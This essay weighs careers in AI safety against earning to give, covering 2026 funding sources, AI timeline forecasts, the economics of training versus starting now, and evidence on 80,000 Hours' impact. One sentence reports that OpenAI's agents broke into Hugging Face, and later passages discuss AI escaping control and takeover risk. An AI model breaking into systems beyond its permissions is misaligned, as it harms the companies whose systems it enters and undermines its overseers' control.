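Several surveys have asked organisations about this. In an informal survey by 80,000 Hours at the 2015 EA Global, the main effective altruism conference, organisations said on average that they were only slightly shorter of people than of money. This is a smaller shortage of people than MacAskill had described, and it doesn't show how much money a recruit is worth to an organisation.

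Later surveys by 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would make up for losing a typical recent recruit for three years. For senior recruits, the answers were often more than $1 million. A figure of $1.2 million would be $400,000 a year, so the example above isn't far-fetched.

But an applicant shouldn't treat such an answer as an estimate of her own value. The question was about losing someone the employer had already chosen and trained, and an employer could easily answer it without considering who would replace that person. A typical recruit is also probably better than one who barely got the job.

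The employers also didn't have to pay the sums they named. An employer that valued its first choice at $400,000 more than its second should be willing to spend heavily on recruitment or offer much higher pay. It may have good reasons not to, such as fairness to existing staff, but a refusal would still be some evidence that the figure is too high. An organisation with a rich funder may also name a large sum more because it has little use for extra money than because the recruit is especially valuable.

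### The money available in late 2026

Tuna and Moskovitz, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving, have provided more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they had donated over $4 billion to all causes and had about $21 billion left between Moskovitz's fortune and their foundation. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

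Much larger sums may be coming from the AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. About half of its employees are in a scheme that matches the shares they donate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged $23 billion and the company's match could add $53 billion.

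This money may not go to AI risk, at least not soon. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and many may prefer to support global health or animals. Donors can also leave money in a charitable account for years before any organisation receives it.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If a tenth of that went to AI alignment and control, annual spending there would rise to $5 billion, from the guide's estimate of $1 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then do a fifth as much good as it does now. An employer that would give up $400,000 for its preferred recruit today might then give up $2 million, while the donor would still have only $150,000. This is a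 reason for donors to give soon, and for people who could either donate or work directly to lean toward direct work.

### Where people or money are scarcer

In technical research in the US and Britain, the main shortage seems to be of people who can lead or assess projects. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as it tripled the team that makes them, and the team thought that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few people to assess them. In September 2026 it also sought founders through *Project Tailwind*, which offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

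Government money is available too. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for about 60 alignment projects, an average of £450,000 each.

Some evidence points the other way. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, describes helping to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 many good ones were growing beyond what the fund could support. One funder can run short while another has money to spare, but a good organisation that the largest funder doesn't like may still badly need donations.

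In China, the shortage is of money rather than talent. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that talented people there would gladly work on AI safety full-time, but independent groups have almost no money to hire them. Foreign donors can't easily fix this, because Chinese rules on philanthropy make independent organisations hard to fund.

In policy, donations can pay for a think tank but can't create a post in a government department. Good Ventures has stopped funding several kinds of organisation, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, so these may be short of money even if policy research as a whole has plenty.

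Ordinary donors seem most useful when they fund advocacy, because legal limits keep out much of the money from large donors. A private foundation can't fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Anthropic's new fund won't pay for either, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, on condition that the group doesn't use it to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026).

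Advocacy is short of organisations as well. In *The Flood*, Leicht says only a handful of groups in Washington can use the money that AI employees will soon have. He worries that giving too much to a few visible groups will provoke a backlash, and says heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. An experienced organiser who starts a new group may therefore help more than another donation to an existing one.

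### What an individual donor can do that a foundation can't

A donor who spends her own money doesn't have to protect an institution's reputation or persuade a committee. She can back an unpopular group, or cover someone's rent while a foundation is still reviewing the application. Coefficient Giving estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If that is right, her $150,000 does as much as $300,000 to $750,000 from Good Ventures. The break-even multiple in the first example was 2.7, so her donation could do more good than a job that an employer would give up $400,000 to have her do.

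But she has to find those projects with less time and information than a professional has. Zvi sensibly advises donors to match their research to the size of the gift. He warns small donors against checking so much that they never give.

Political giving needs much less money. American law allows a person to give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The campaign can spend this on whatever it needs, including staff. Outside groups called super PACs can spend millions but can't coordinate with the candidate. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations worth over $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The largest sum, $186,000, went to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law.

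Yet this is only a modest argument for earning to give. Donations are limited to $7,000 per candidate, so someone with $150,000 would need more than 20 candidates to use it all, while a researcher on an ordinary salary could afford to give $3,500 to one. Only citizens and permanent residents can give, so many of 80,000 Hours' readers can't. A high earner gains more from being able to fund lobbying groups, which have no limit on donation size.

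### When the money comes from AI companies

Many people who worry about AI could earn their highest salaries at the companies building it. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for long-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. With the match, a long-serving employee's $150,000 gift would become $600,000, well above the $400,000 in the example, and a newer employee's would become $300,000.

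But those figures don't include any harm the job does. 80,000 Hours' rule is that the work must be harmless, which would rule out an engineer taking a job making models more capable in order to fund safety research. A doctor who donates $50,000 avoids that problem.

The donors may also change the field without meaning to. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share colleagues, information, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their donations will tend to favour similar work even without coordination. The post concedes that staff disagree and that some may fund the company's critics, much as drug company employees donate to groups critical of their industry. According to the post, the donations themselves will show whether they favour similar work. Until then, a donor from another industry has a good reason to look first at groups that AI employees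 might be reluctant to fund.

Her income would also hold up better in a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft thought the chance was probably above 10%. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other major funders also have a lot invested in AI, so most of the field's money could shrink at once, much as it did after FTX collapsed. Another commenter replied that this might not matter, because a crash would probably slow AI progress and reduce the need for the money. Even if the risk fell, though, organisations would still have to pay salaries.

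An employee who already owns valuable shares faces a different choice from someone deciding whether to join. Giving the shares away doesn't require her to keep working on the models. Once she can sell them, she can leave, do direct work herself and pay others to do it too.

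## If AI may advance quickly, should you train first or start now?

80,000 Hours' standard plan of exploring, building career capital and then deploying it takes time. Exploring alone lasts until a person feels ready to bet on one path for at least a few years. An older version of the advice gave rough ages for each stage: exploring from 18 to 24, building from 25 to 35, and deploying from 36, because most people are most productive between 40 and 60. A 22-year-old who follows that timeline will start deploying their career capital in 2040, which may be too late if AI transforms the world in the 2030s.

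### From consulting to specific skills

In its early years, 80,000 Hours often recommended management consulting to graduates who hadn't settled on a path, because a well-known employer and general business skills would help them almost anywhere. It later put more weight on the skills that particular paths need. To build career capital, it now suggests small, growing organisations, entry routes into policy, and short projects that give people a skill or achievement they can prove. It still recommends large employers with a reputation for high performance. It also tells people to consider graduate school but not to drift into it.

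A general credential keeps its value if plans change. Suppose two years in consulting would raise a graduate's later output by 30% whatever she did next, while two years of learning AI policy would double it in that field and add nothing elsewhere. The policy training is better if she has more than a 30% chance of staying in the field. Consulting looks even worse if time is short, because a small gain takes many years to make up for two years of preparation.

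### How long training takes to pay off

Let T be the number of years in which a person's work can still make a difference. If she starts now and does one unit of good a year, she does T units in all. If she first spends two years on training that doubles her output, she does 2(T − 2). The two are equal when T is four years. In general, training that takes d years and multiplies later output by m pays off if

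$$T > \frac{md}{m-1}$$

Some guesses show how much the answer varies:

| Preparation | Time | Later output | Pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about AI policy | 1 month | × 1.2 | 6 months |
| Full-time course | 3 months | × 1.2 | 18 months |
| Specific training | 2 years | × 2 | 4 years |
| Doctorate | 5 years | × 3 | 7.5 years |
| Consulting | 2 years | × 1.3 | 8.7 years |

Nobody knows T, so she has to weigh several possibilities. This table compares two-year training that doubles output with starting now, under a longer and a shorter forecast:

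| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 15 | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer forecast | 30% | 30% | 40% | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Shorter forecast | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Under the longer forecast, training first is far ahead, although there is a 30% chance that it yields nothing. Almost all of its lead comes from the 15-year scenario, where it yields 26 units and starting now yields 15. Even with a 60% chance of only two useful years, training first is very slightly ahead.

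This comparison favors training too much, because people also learn by working. If two years in the job would raise her output by 50%, starting now yields 11.2 under the longer forecast, still a little less than training. Under the shorter forecast, it yields 5.3, compared with 4.4 for training. The break-even point moves from four years to six.

The table also counts a year of work equally in every scenario. But each year's work may matter more if time is short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. If you learn nothing on the job, starting now is better under the longer forecast only if a year of work in the two-year scenario counts at least about 7.8 times as much as a year in the others. Under the shorter forecast, 1.2 times as much is enough.

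### What forecasters expect

By November 2026, some well-known forecasters roughly agreed with the shorter forecast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expected an AI that could take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its members put the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance that an AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

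The main cause of the change was a report by METR, which tests AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

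The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2025 its model gave central dates of May 2031 for AI that could write software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese editor 一色 (Isshiki). In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus had already celebrated the group's move to later dates and written that AGI wasn't coming in 2027. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, Lifland had moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. A graduate who began a two-year course in December 2025 because the model pointed to 2031 would have been less than halfway through when Lifland's forecast moved to 2027.

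The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Its definition of AGI is also demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research years before it was better than nearly every lawyer and therapist. Still, the definitions probably don't explain a gap of 20 years, because the AI Futures Project thinks AI could do all white-collar work by 2028.

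80,000 Hours' own best guess, 2030 to 2035, is between the two and fits the longer forecast better.

Sceptics of the early dates also have new evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. By his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would imply.

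In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that organisations will take decades to adapt to AI, much as factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He allows that self-improving AI could break this pattern. His argument is strongest for AI's effects on the economy. It is less reassuring about an AI that escapes control inside the company that built it, because such an AI wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adapt.

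People who expected fast AI progress have recently made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but 18 months of progress on measurable tasks can't show how hard the last steps will be.

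None of these dates marks the exact end of T. A person's work might stop mattering when AI takes over research, or later, or well before then if companies and governments have already made the important decisions. Zvi also points out that a deliberate slowdown would lengthen timelines, so people who campaign for one are trying to increase T for everyone.

### Does a year count for more if time is short?

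MacAskill and Mia Taylor examine this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "leverage" to mean how much good some work would do if AI arrived at a given time, which differs from its meaning in the career formula. They compare worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and leave aside how likely each is.

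For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, they define it as

$$\text{good done} = \text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

Avoiding a takeover is worth less if the world is likely to go wrong in some other way, but people who argue for concentrating on short timelines usually discuss only the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and having those people reason and bargain well afterwards. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 21%. For 2035 they are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which multiply to 27%.

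Avoiding a takeover is therefore worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 by Taylor's estimate, and 1.5 times by MacAskill's. The main reason is that very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both estimates fall again for 2045, because they think China is then more likely to lead and that a Chinese lead carries a higher risk of concentrated power. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but Forethought gives 0.14. The slip doesn't affect the comparison of 2027 with 2035.)

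Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can achieve this larger cut. They think donors usually can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit in those scenarios. They are unsure of all these conclusions, and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made their estimates on a different day.

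Their adjustment is small compared with the effect of neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic, the good done by a year's work is inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the total work done on AI risk grows at that rate, it will be 3.5 to 18 times as large by the deadline in the 15-year scenario as in the two-year scenario, and each year's work will do proportionally less good.

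Under the longer forecast, training first is still better with 10% growth, by 15.1 to 12.0 (counting a year's work in the 15-year scenario as one unit), but starting now is better with 25% growth, by 30.9 to 27.2. The two are equal at about 20%. Under the shorter forecast, starting now is better even with 10% growth. Spending on AI alignment and control has grown much faster than 20% a year over the past decade, so neglectedness is a serious reason to start early. But the calculation assumes that all hours of work are equally well targeted. Forethought expects people to understand the problem better after another eight or 18 years, which would make later work more useful.

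In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs many of the same considerations and finds it hard to tell whether they favor acting on short or long timelines. Besides neglectedness, he says, acting on short timelines has the advantage that people can predict roughly who will build the technology and how. In favor of longer timelines, many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty, also has to happen in sequence, and the present American administration may be unusually unreceptive.

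He also shows why the danger of short timelines can be a reason to prepare for either early or late AI. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so preparing for that case can prevent the most harm. But if catastrophe is nearly certain when AI arrives early, such work may be hopeless, and people would do better to prepare for the later arrivals that humanity might survive.

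A simpler argument for acting on short timelines is that preparing for AI to arrive early is urgent, while preparing for a late arrival can wait. If AI hasn't arrived by 2029, people can make longer plans then. Delaney agrees that it's easier to switch from short plans to long ones than the reverse. But the argument fails for projects that take years to develop. Someone who wants China to have a strong AI safety community by 2035, or wants a sympathetic state legislator to become a senator, has to start early.

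### What a month's delay costs

In her November appeal, Rodriguez used a calculation by Claire Zabel to persuade people to act at once. Someone with a year left who needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed has nine useful months. Waiting a month leaves her eight, a loss of one ninth, or about 11%, so Rodriguez's "more than 10%" is correct. Each further month of delay takes away another useful month, which is a larger share of those remaining.

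That percentage applies only if there is one year left. For a month's delay, it is 3% with three years left and 0.9% with ten. Averaging over the scenarios gives about 1.1% for the longer forecast and 2.1% for the shorter one. These figures are still good reasons not to put off a decision for a year, but they don't justify choosing the wrong job to save a month.

The calculation also gives the month of waiting no value. Suppose she now works on malaria and would do three times as much good on AI risk. Count each month of malaria work as 1 and each month of AI risk work as 3. If she stays in her job while she looks for a new one, switching now gives three months at the lower rate and nine at the higher, or 3 + 27 = 30. Waiting a month gives four months at the lower rate and eight at the higher, or 4 + 24 = 28, which is about 7% less.

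Allowing three months for the switch may also be optimistic, given how many applications fail. If it takes nine months, only three useful months remain, and a person who stops her malaria work to prepare would do 9 units of good instead of the 12 she would have done by staying. So believing that only a year is left strengthens the case for switching for people who can do it quickly and weakens it for everyone else.

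### Short training programmes

A short course or fellowship seems a natural compromise. Rodriguez recommends online courses, including those from BlueDot, which trains newcomers to AI safety. Research fellowships offer a few months of supervised work to people who may already have strong technical skills.

Programmes often report how many of their former participants now work in the field. A high figure is encouraging but doesn't measure how much the programme helped, because participants might have found jobs anyway, particularly if the programme accepts fewer than 3% of applicants, as many fellowships reportedly do. A better test would compare participants with applicants the programme only just turned down, but such comparisons seem to be rare.

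Suppose 70% of fellows find work in the field within a year, and so do 50% of the people who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship's effect is then closer to 20 percentage points than to 70. That would still be worth three months to someone with more than about ten and a half months of useful time left, assuming she would otherwise have started work immediately. The gain to the field is smaller if the fellow takes a job that an almost equally good applicant would have filled.

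Online courses are easier to get into, so their results are harder to predict for any one person. But a person can take one in the evenings without leaving her job, and she loses little if she drops out after two weeks. She may also learn something about her fit for the work.

### A student, a professional and an official

Delaney thinks people should focus on different AI timelines even if they agree on the forecast. In Delaney's view, staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. The break-even calculation supports this, because what people gain from training depends on what they can already do.

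A student considering a doctorate has the hardest choice. Suppose the doctorate takes five years, during which she does half as much useful work as she would in a research job. If it then triples her output, the doctorate yields about 14 under the longer forecast, against 8.1 for the job, and 4.6 against 4.2 under the shorter one. If it only doubles her output, the doctorate still yields more than the job under the longer forecast (about 10 against 8.1), but less under the shorter one (3.6 against 4.2). Doubling may be more realistic, since she would also learn a lot in five years of employment.

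These figures apply only if she has a research job to turn down. If she can't get one, the doctorate only has to be better than whatever else she would do. She can apply for both jobs and doctorates, choose a thesis topic that is useful before she graduates, and leave the doctorate early if a much better job comes up. Enrolling because she doesn't know what else to do would be the kind of drifting that 80,000 Hours warns against.

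A mid-career professional, such as an experienced operations manager or security engineer, already has most of her career capital and mainly lacks knowledge of the field. If a three-month course raised her output by 20%, she would make up for the lost work 18 months after starting it. Evening study would bring a net gain sooner, since it takes no time away from useful work, while a second degree would be much harder to justify. Zabel's calculation also fits her best, because she may actually be able to switch in three months.

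A senior official with some authority over AI policy should almost certainly start now, probably in the post she already holds. If a month of reading made her 20% more effective, she would make up for the lost time within six months. But leaving for a two-year fellowship would mean giving up her influence in the years when, if the early forecasts are right, the government makes its most important decisions. An election or a reshuffle could also remove her long before AGI arrives. An official whose job is unrelated to AI is closer to the mid-career professional, and should first ask whether she could move to a relevant department.

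### If the bet is wrong

Someone who skips training because she expects AI within two years may find that she had 15 years. In the simple model, she then does 15 units of good instead of 26, or 42% less. If she trains and AI arrives in two years, she loses only two units, though they may have been unusually valuable.

She can avoid most of the larger loss by working for two years and then training for two. She would then do 24 units in the 15-year scenario, almost as many as if she had trained first, and two units instead of none if AI arrives in two years. If every year counts equally, this plan yields 11.4 units under the longer forecast, slightly less than the 12.2 from training first. Under the shorter forecast it comes out ahead, with 4.8. For it to come out ahead under the longer forecast too, a year in the two-year scenario needs to count only 2.3 times as much as other years, instead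 of 7.8.

The plan works only if she is still able and willing to train two years later. She may have children by then, or no savings, or a salary she doesn't want to give up. She also has to notice that her forecast was wrong, and people who have spent two years in a community that expects advanced AI at any moment may predict a later date and keep working instead of training. Deciding at the start when she will reconsider would help.

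Narayanan worries about people in Silicon Valley who are trying to make as much money as they can before AI makes their skills worthless. If AI turns out to amplify people's abilities instead, he says, they may have missed the best time in history to build skills that complement it. A person who rushes into AI safety may learn a great deal from the work, but if she spends two years on urgent tasks that teach her nothing, she could miss the same chance.

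Zvi, who takes the chance of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. For most people, a fallback means keeping some savings and a profession they can return to. A nurse who takes a year's leave to work on AI policy has both. If she sells her house to pay for the year, she may not be able to afford the training she needs if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2028.

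## Does the advice change careers for the better?

Someone who reads a career guide and later moves into AI safety might have done so anyway, and the move may do no good. 80,000 Hours has reasonable evidence that many of its readers change their plans. It has weaker evidence that its advice is the reason, and very little direct evidence that the changes help anyone.

### Counting changed plans

80,000 Hours first counted "significant plan changes", which its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defines as 20% shifts in someone's plans that are plausibly due to the organisation. By December 2013 the staff had collected 107, more than 60 of them through a survey of users. This is a low bar, since a person's plans can shift by 20% without her changing jobs.

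For the next count, the staff advertised a survey in their newsletter, on their blog and on social media, and offered a $200 prize to one respondent. According to 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), 218 people replied, and 85 (39%) said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly. The staff then removed 13 whom they had counted the year before. The survey has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. People whose plans had changed also had more reason to answer.

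80,000 Hours later weighted each career change by how much good it expected the change to do, at 0.1, 1 or 10 points, and eventually at 100 or 1,000. 80,000 Hours (2018) generally gave at least 10 points to a successful move into one of its priority paths if it had played an important part in the move. By late 2016 the total was about 1,500 points, which could mean 1,500 changes worth 1 point each or 150 worth 10. Most of that year's growth came from smaller changes. The staff became stricter over time about what earned 10 points, and thought this made their 2018 count of such changes about 20% too low.

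### Did the advice cause the changes?

Open Philanthropy (2017), the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, relied on 80,000 Hours' own count when it cited the 1,500 points in its case for a grant to the organisation. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation, later contacted people behind several of the most valuable changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave the organisation a much smaller role than it had claimed, and she estimated that it had overstated its impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

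80,000 Hours says it was too ready to believe people who said it had changed the direction of their careers, especially if they already had ties to effective altruism and other groups were helping them too. When it had only brought a change forward, it also ignored the career capital the person would have built in the meantime. In *Our mistakes*, a list it kept until early 2023, the organisation calls this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

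Cotra's check is some of the best evidence available, because a funder has good reason to want an accurate answer. But it covered only some of the top cases, and even a careful interview depends on people's guesses about how their lives would have gone otherwise.

80,000 Hours replaced its points with two measures. One was "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years" (DIPY), which the staff estimated from detailed case studies. The estimates took hundreds of hours, lagged by years and required judgement calls that staff often disagreed about. The staff last did the case studies in 2020 and say they don't put much weight on the results. The adjustment for impact also depends on the ranking of problems. Someone who thinks AI safety research achieves nothing would value a move into it at zero, even if the advice had clearly caused the move.

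The other measure counts people who had a better than 30% chance of taking a new job or graduate course because of 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 266 of 2,138 respondents met this test. If the chance was only just above 30% for each person, the advice caused about 80 of those moves. About half of respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Another 26, or 1%, said it had reduced their impact, mostly by demoralising them or leading them into work that suited them badly.

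The number of respondents was less than 1% of the number of newsletter subscribers at the time (279,000), so they may not be typical users. People harmed by the advice are probably less likely to keep reading the newsletter and answer its surveys. A coding error also hid 14 key questions from many respondents, though staff emailed those respondents afterwards. In a summary of the survey, 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans, so the two organisations would count some people twice if each took full credit for them.

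The Effective Altruism Survey, which 80,000 Hours doesn't run, provides more independent evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents in 2024 said the organisation was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, a higher share than for anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. The survey is good evidence of influence within the movement, but it can't show whether that influence was beneficial, and it leaves out people whom the advice put off the movement.

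80,000 Hours now says in its newsletter's description that it has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers to AI risk. The number is believable, since 80,000 Hours has advised more than 7,500 people one to one, but the organisation doesn't define "supported" or say how many would have moved anyway. When asked on the EA Forum for more detail about its cost-effectiveness, it replied that much of its impact data contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses that it can't share. That is a fair reason not to publish the data, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

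### Evidence from employers

Employers can confirm some things that users can only guess at. 80,000 Hours' headhunting team carried out 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and had learnt of 24 placements in which its search made some difference, or about one in 20 searches. In 15 cases in 2025, an employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't already considering. 80,000 Hours says these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. But the employer might have hired somebody else, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it wouldn't have found that particular person.

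80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board in late 2025 and learnt of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. Employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024. Some of the people hired might have found the same vacancy elsewhere, so 181 is an upper limit on how many of those hires the board caused. The true number of placements may be higher, because many people never report finding a job. 80,000 Hours thought its earlier count might be up to three times too low.

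Audience figures can look good even when few careers change. 80,000 Hours' newsletter subscribers doubled between 2022 and 2024. The organization spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years, and thought it was generally meeting expectations until a 2025 analysis led it to cut the budget.

### What experiments have found

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of 80,000 Hours' advice. The closest evidence comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals. It ran two randomised trials and described them in a post on the EA Forum. In one, it offered a one-hour call, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, to 68 of 134 applicants and turned the others away. In the other, it offered a nine-week online course to 161 of 321 applicants, and 42 of the 161 finished it.

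Six months after applying, people offered a call reported more action on their careers than those turned away. For instance, about one in ten more had secured a new role that they thought would help animals. On average, they rated their expected impact about a quarter of a step higher on the survey's scale. The course mainly affected plans, with about one in five more people reporting small changes to their long-term plans. Neither service seemed to change attitudes, such as views about which causes matter most.

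These results are only suggestive. More people dropped out of the control groups than out of the groups offered help, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. When Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids the dropout problem, and found the results promising. But it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, when many plans wouldn't yet have led to a job.

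The trial of calls was also too small to be conclusive. If 20% of the people turned away found a new role, compared with 30% of those offered a call, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about 15 points either way with 134 people. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 300 people in each group. 80,000 Hours could probably find them, since it received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. It could choose at random which applicants close to its cut-off to offer a call.

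Psychologists have studied ordinary career counselling much more. *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) pooled 57 studies and found an average benefit of about 0.35 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who received help ahead of about 64% of those who didn't. These studies mostly measured outcomes such as how decided people felt and how confident they were about choosing. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) pooled 47 studies and found that the odds of finding a job were 2.67 times as high for people who received help with their search. If 30% would have found work without help, about 53% would with it.

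So career help can work, but these studies don't test 80,000 Hours' main claim. A counsellor succeeds if an undecided student confidently chooses accountancy, whereas 80,000 Hours wants her to choose work that does more good. Measuring her confidence or whether she has a job doesn't show whether she did.

### Advice that 80,000 Hours withdrew

80,000 Hours' list of its mistakes includes advice that people may have spent years following. It once put management consulting and technology start-ups at the top of its career ranking. By December 2017 it thought these were rarely the best early jobs for people focused on its top problems, and it planned to publish an article saying so in January. A year later it still hadn't published it, and the old article had continued to misrepresent its views. 80,000 Hours says it should have added a warning to its guide a year earlier than it did.

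A graduate who read the guide in early 2018 could therefore have taken a consulting job on advice that the staff no longer believed. She would have gained a good salary and some general skills. But on the guesses in the previous section, someone who spends two years in consulting needs nearly nine years to break even, which for her would be around 2027. Nobody seems to have counted how many readers did this.

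The advice on technical AI safety changed too. In early 2018, experts told 80,000 Hours that researchers in the field should be able to get into one of the world's top three machine learning PhD programmes. It settled on the top ten, but some people it had advised in 2017 were already following an easier standard, and it wasn't sure enough of the new one to tell them to switch. Most were studying machine learning, which left them good alternatives in policy, engineering or earning to give.

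In a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person they advised published work to advance their career and later regretted it, because it might contribute to dangerous technologies. Such a mistake can harm people other than the person advised.

Readers also misjudged how strongly the staff felt about AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, committed members of the effective altruism community overestimated how much 80,000 Hours valued AI careers relative to its other longtermist priorities by a factor of two to five. By July 2022 the staff thought they had probably overcorrected and were understating AI's importance. People who changed their career plans because of either impression were acting on a view the staff didn't hold.

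Few organisations publish their errors in this much detail. But since the list stops in early 2023, it doesn't cover any advice given under the AGI strategy.

### The cost of a career change

80,000 Hours argued in 2016, when it was still very small, that its impact each year already justified that year's costs. Its *Financial accounts* show spending of $220,000 for 2012 and 2013 combined, or about $2,000 for each of the 107 early plan changes. Its 2025 budget, the latest it has published, was $10.43 million.

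Dividing that budget by the 181 new placements gives about $58,000 each. If half of them would have happened anyway, which is roughly the correction that Cotra's check suggests, the cost per change doubles:

| What is counted | If the advice caused every change | If half would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 181 job-board placements, 2025 budget | $58,000 | $115,000 |
| Three times as many placements, 2025 budget | $19,000 | $38,000 |
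| 1,000 moves into AI risk work, all costs from 2012 to 2025 | $49,000 | $97,000 |

The last row uses actual spending of $38.2 million to the end of 2024 plus the 2025 budget. It leaves out 2026, for which there are no published accounts.

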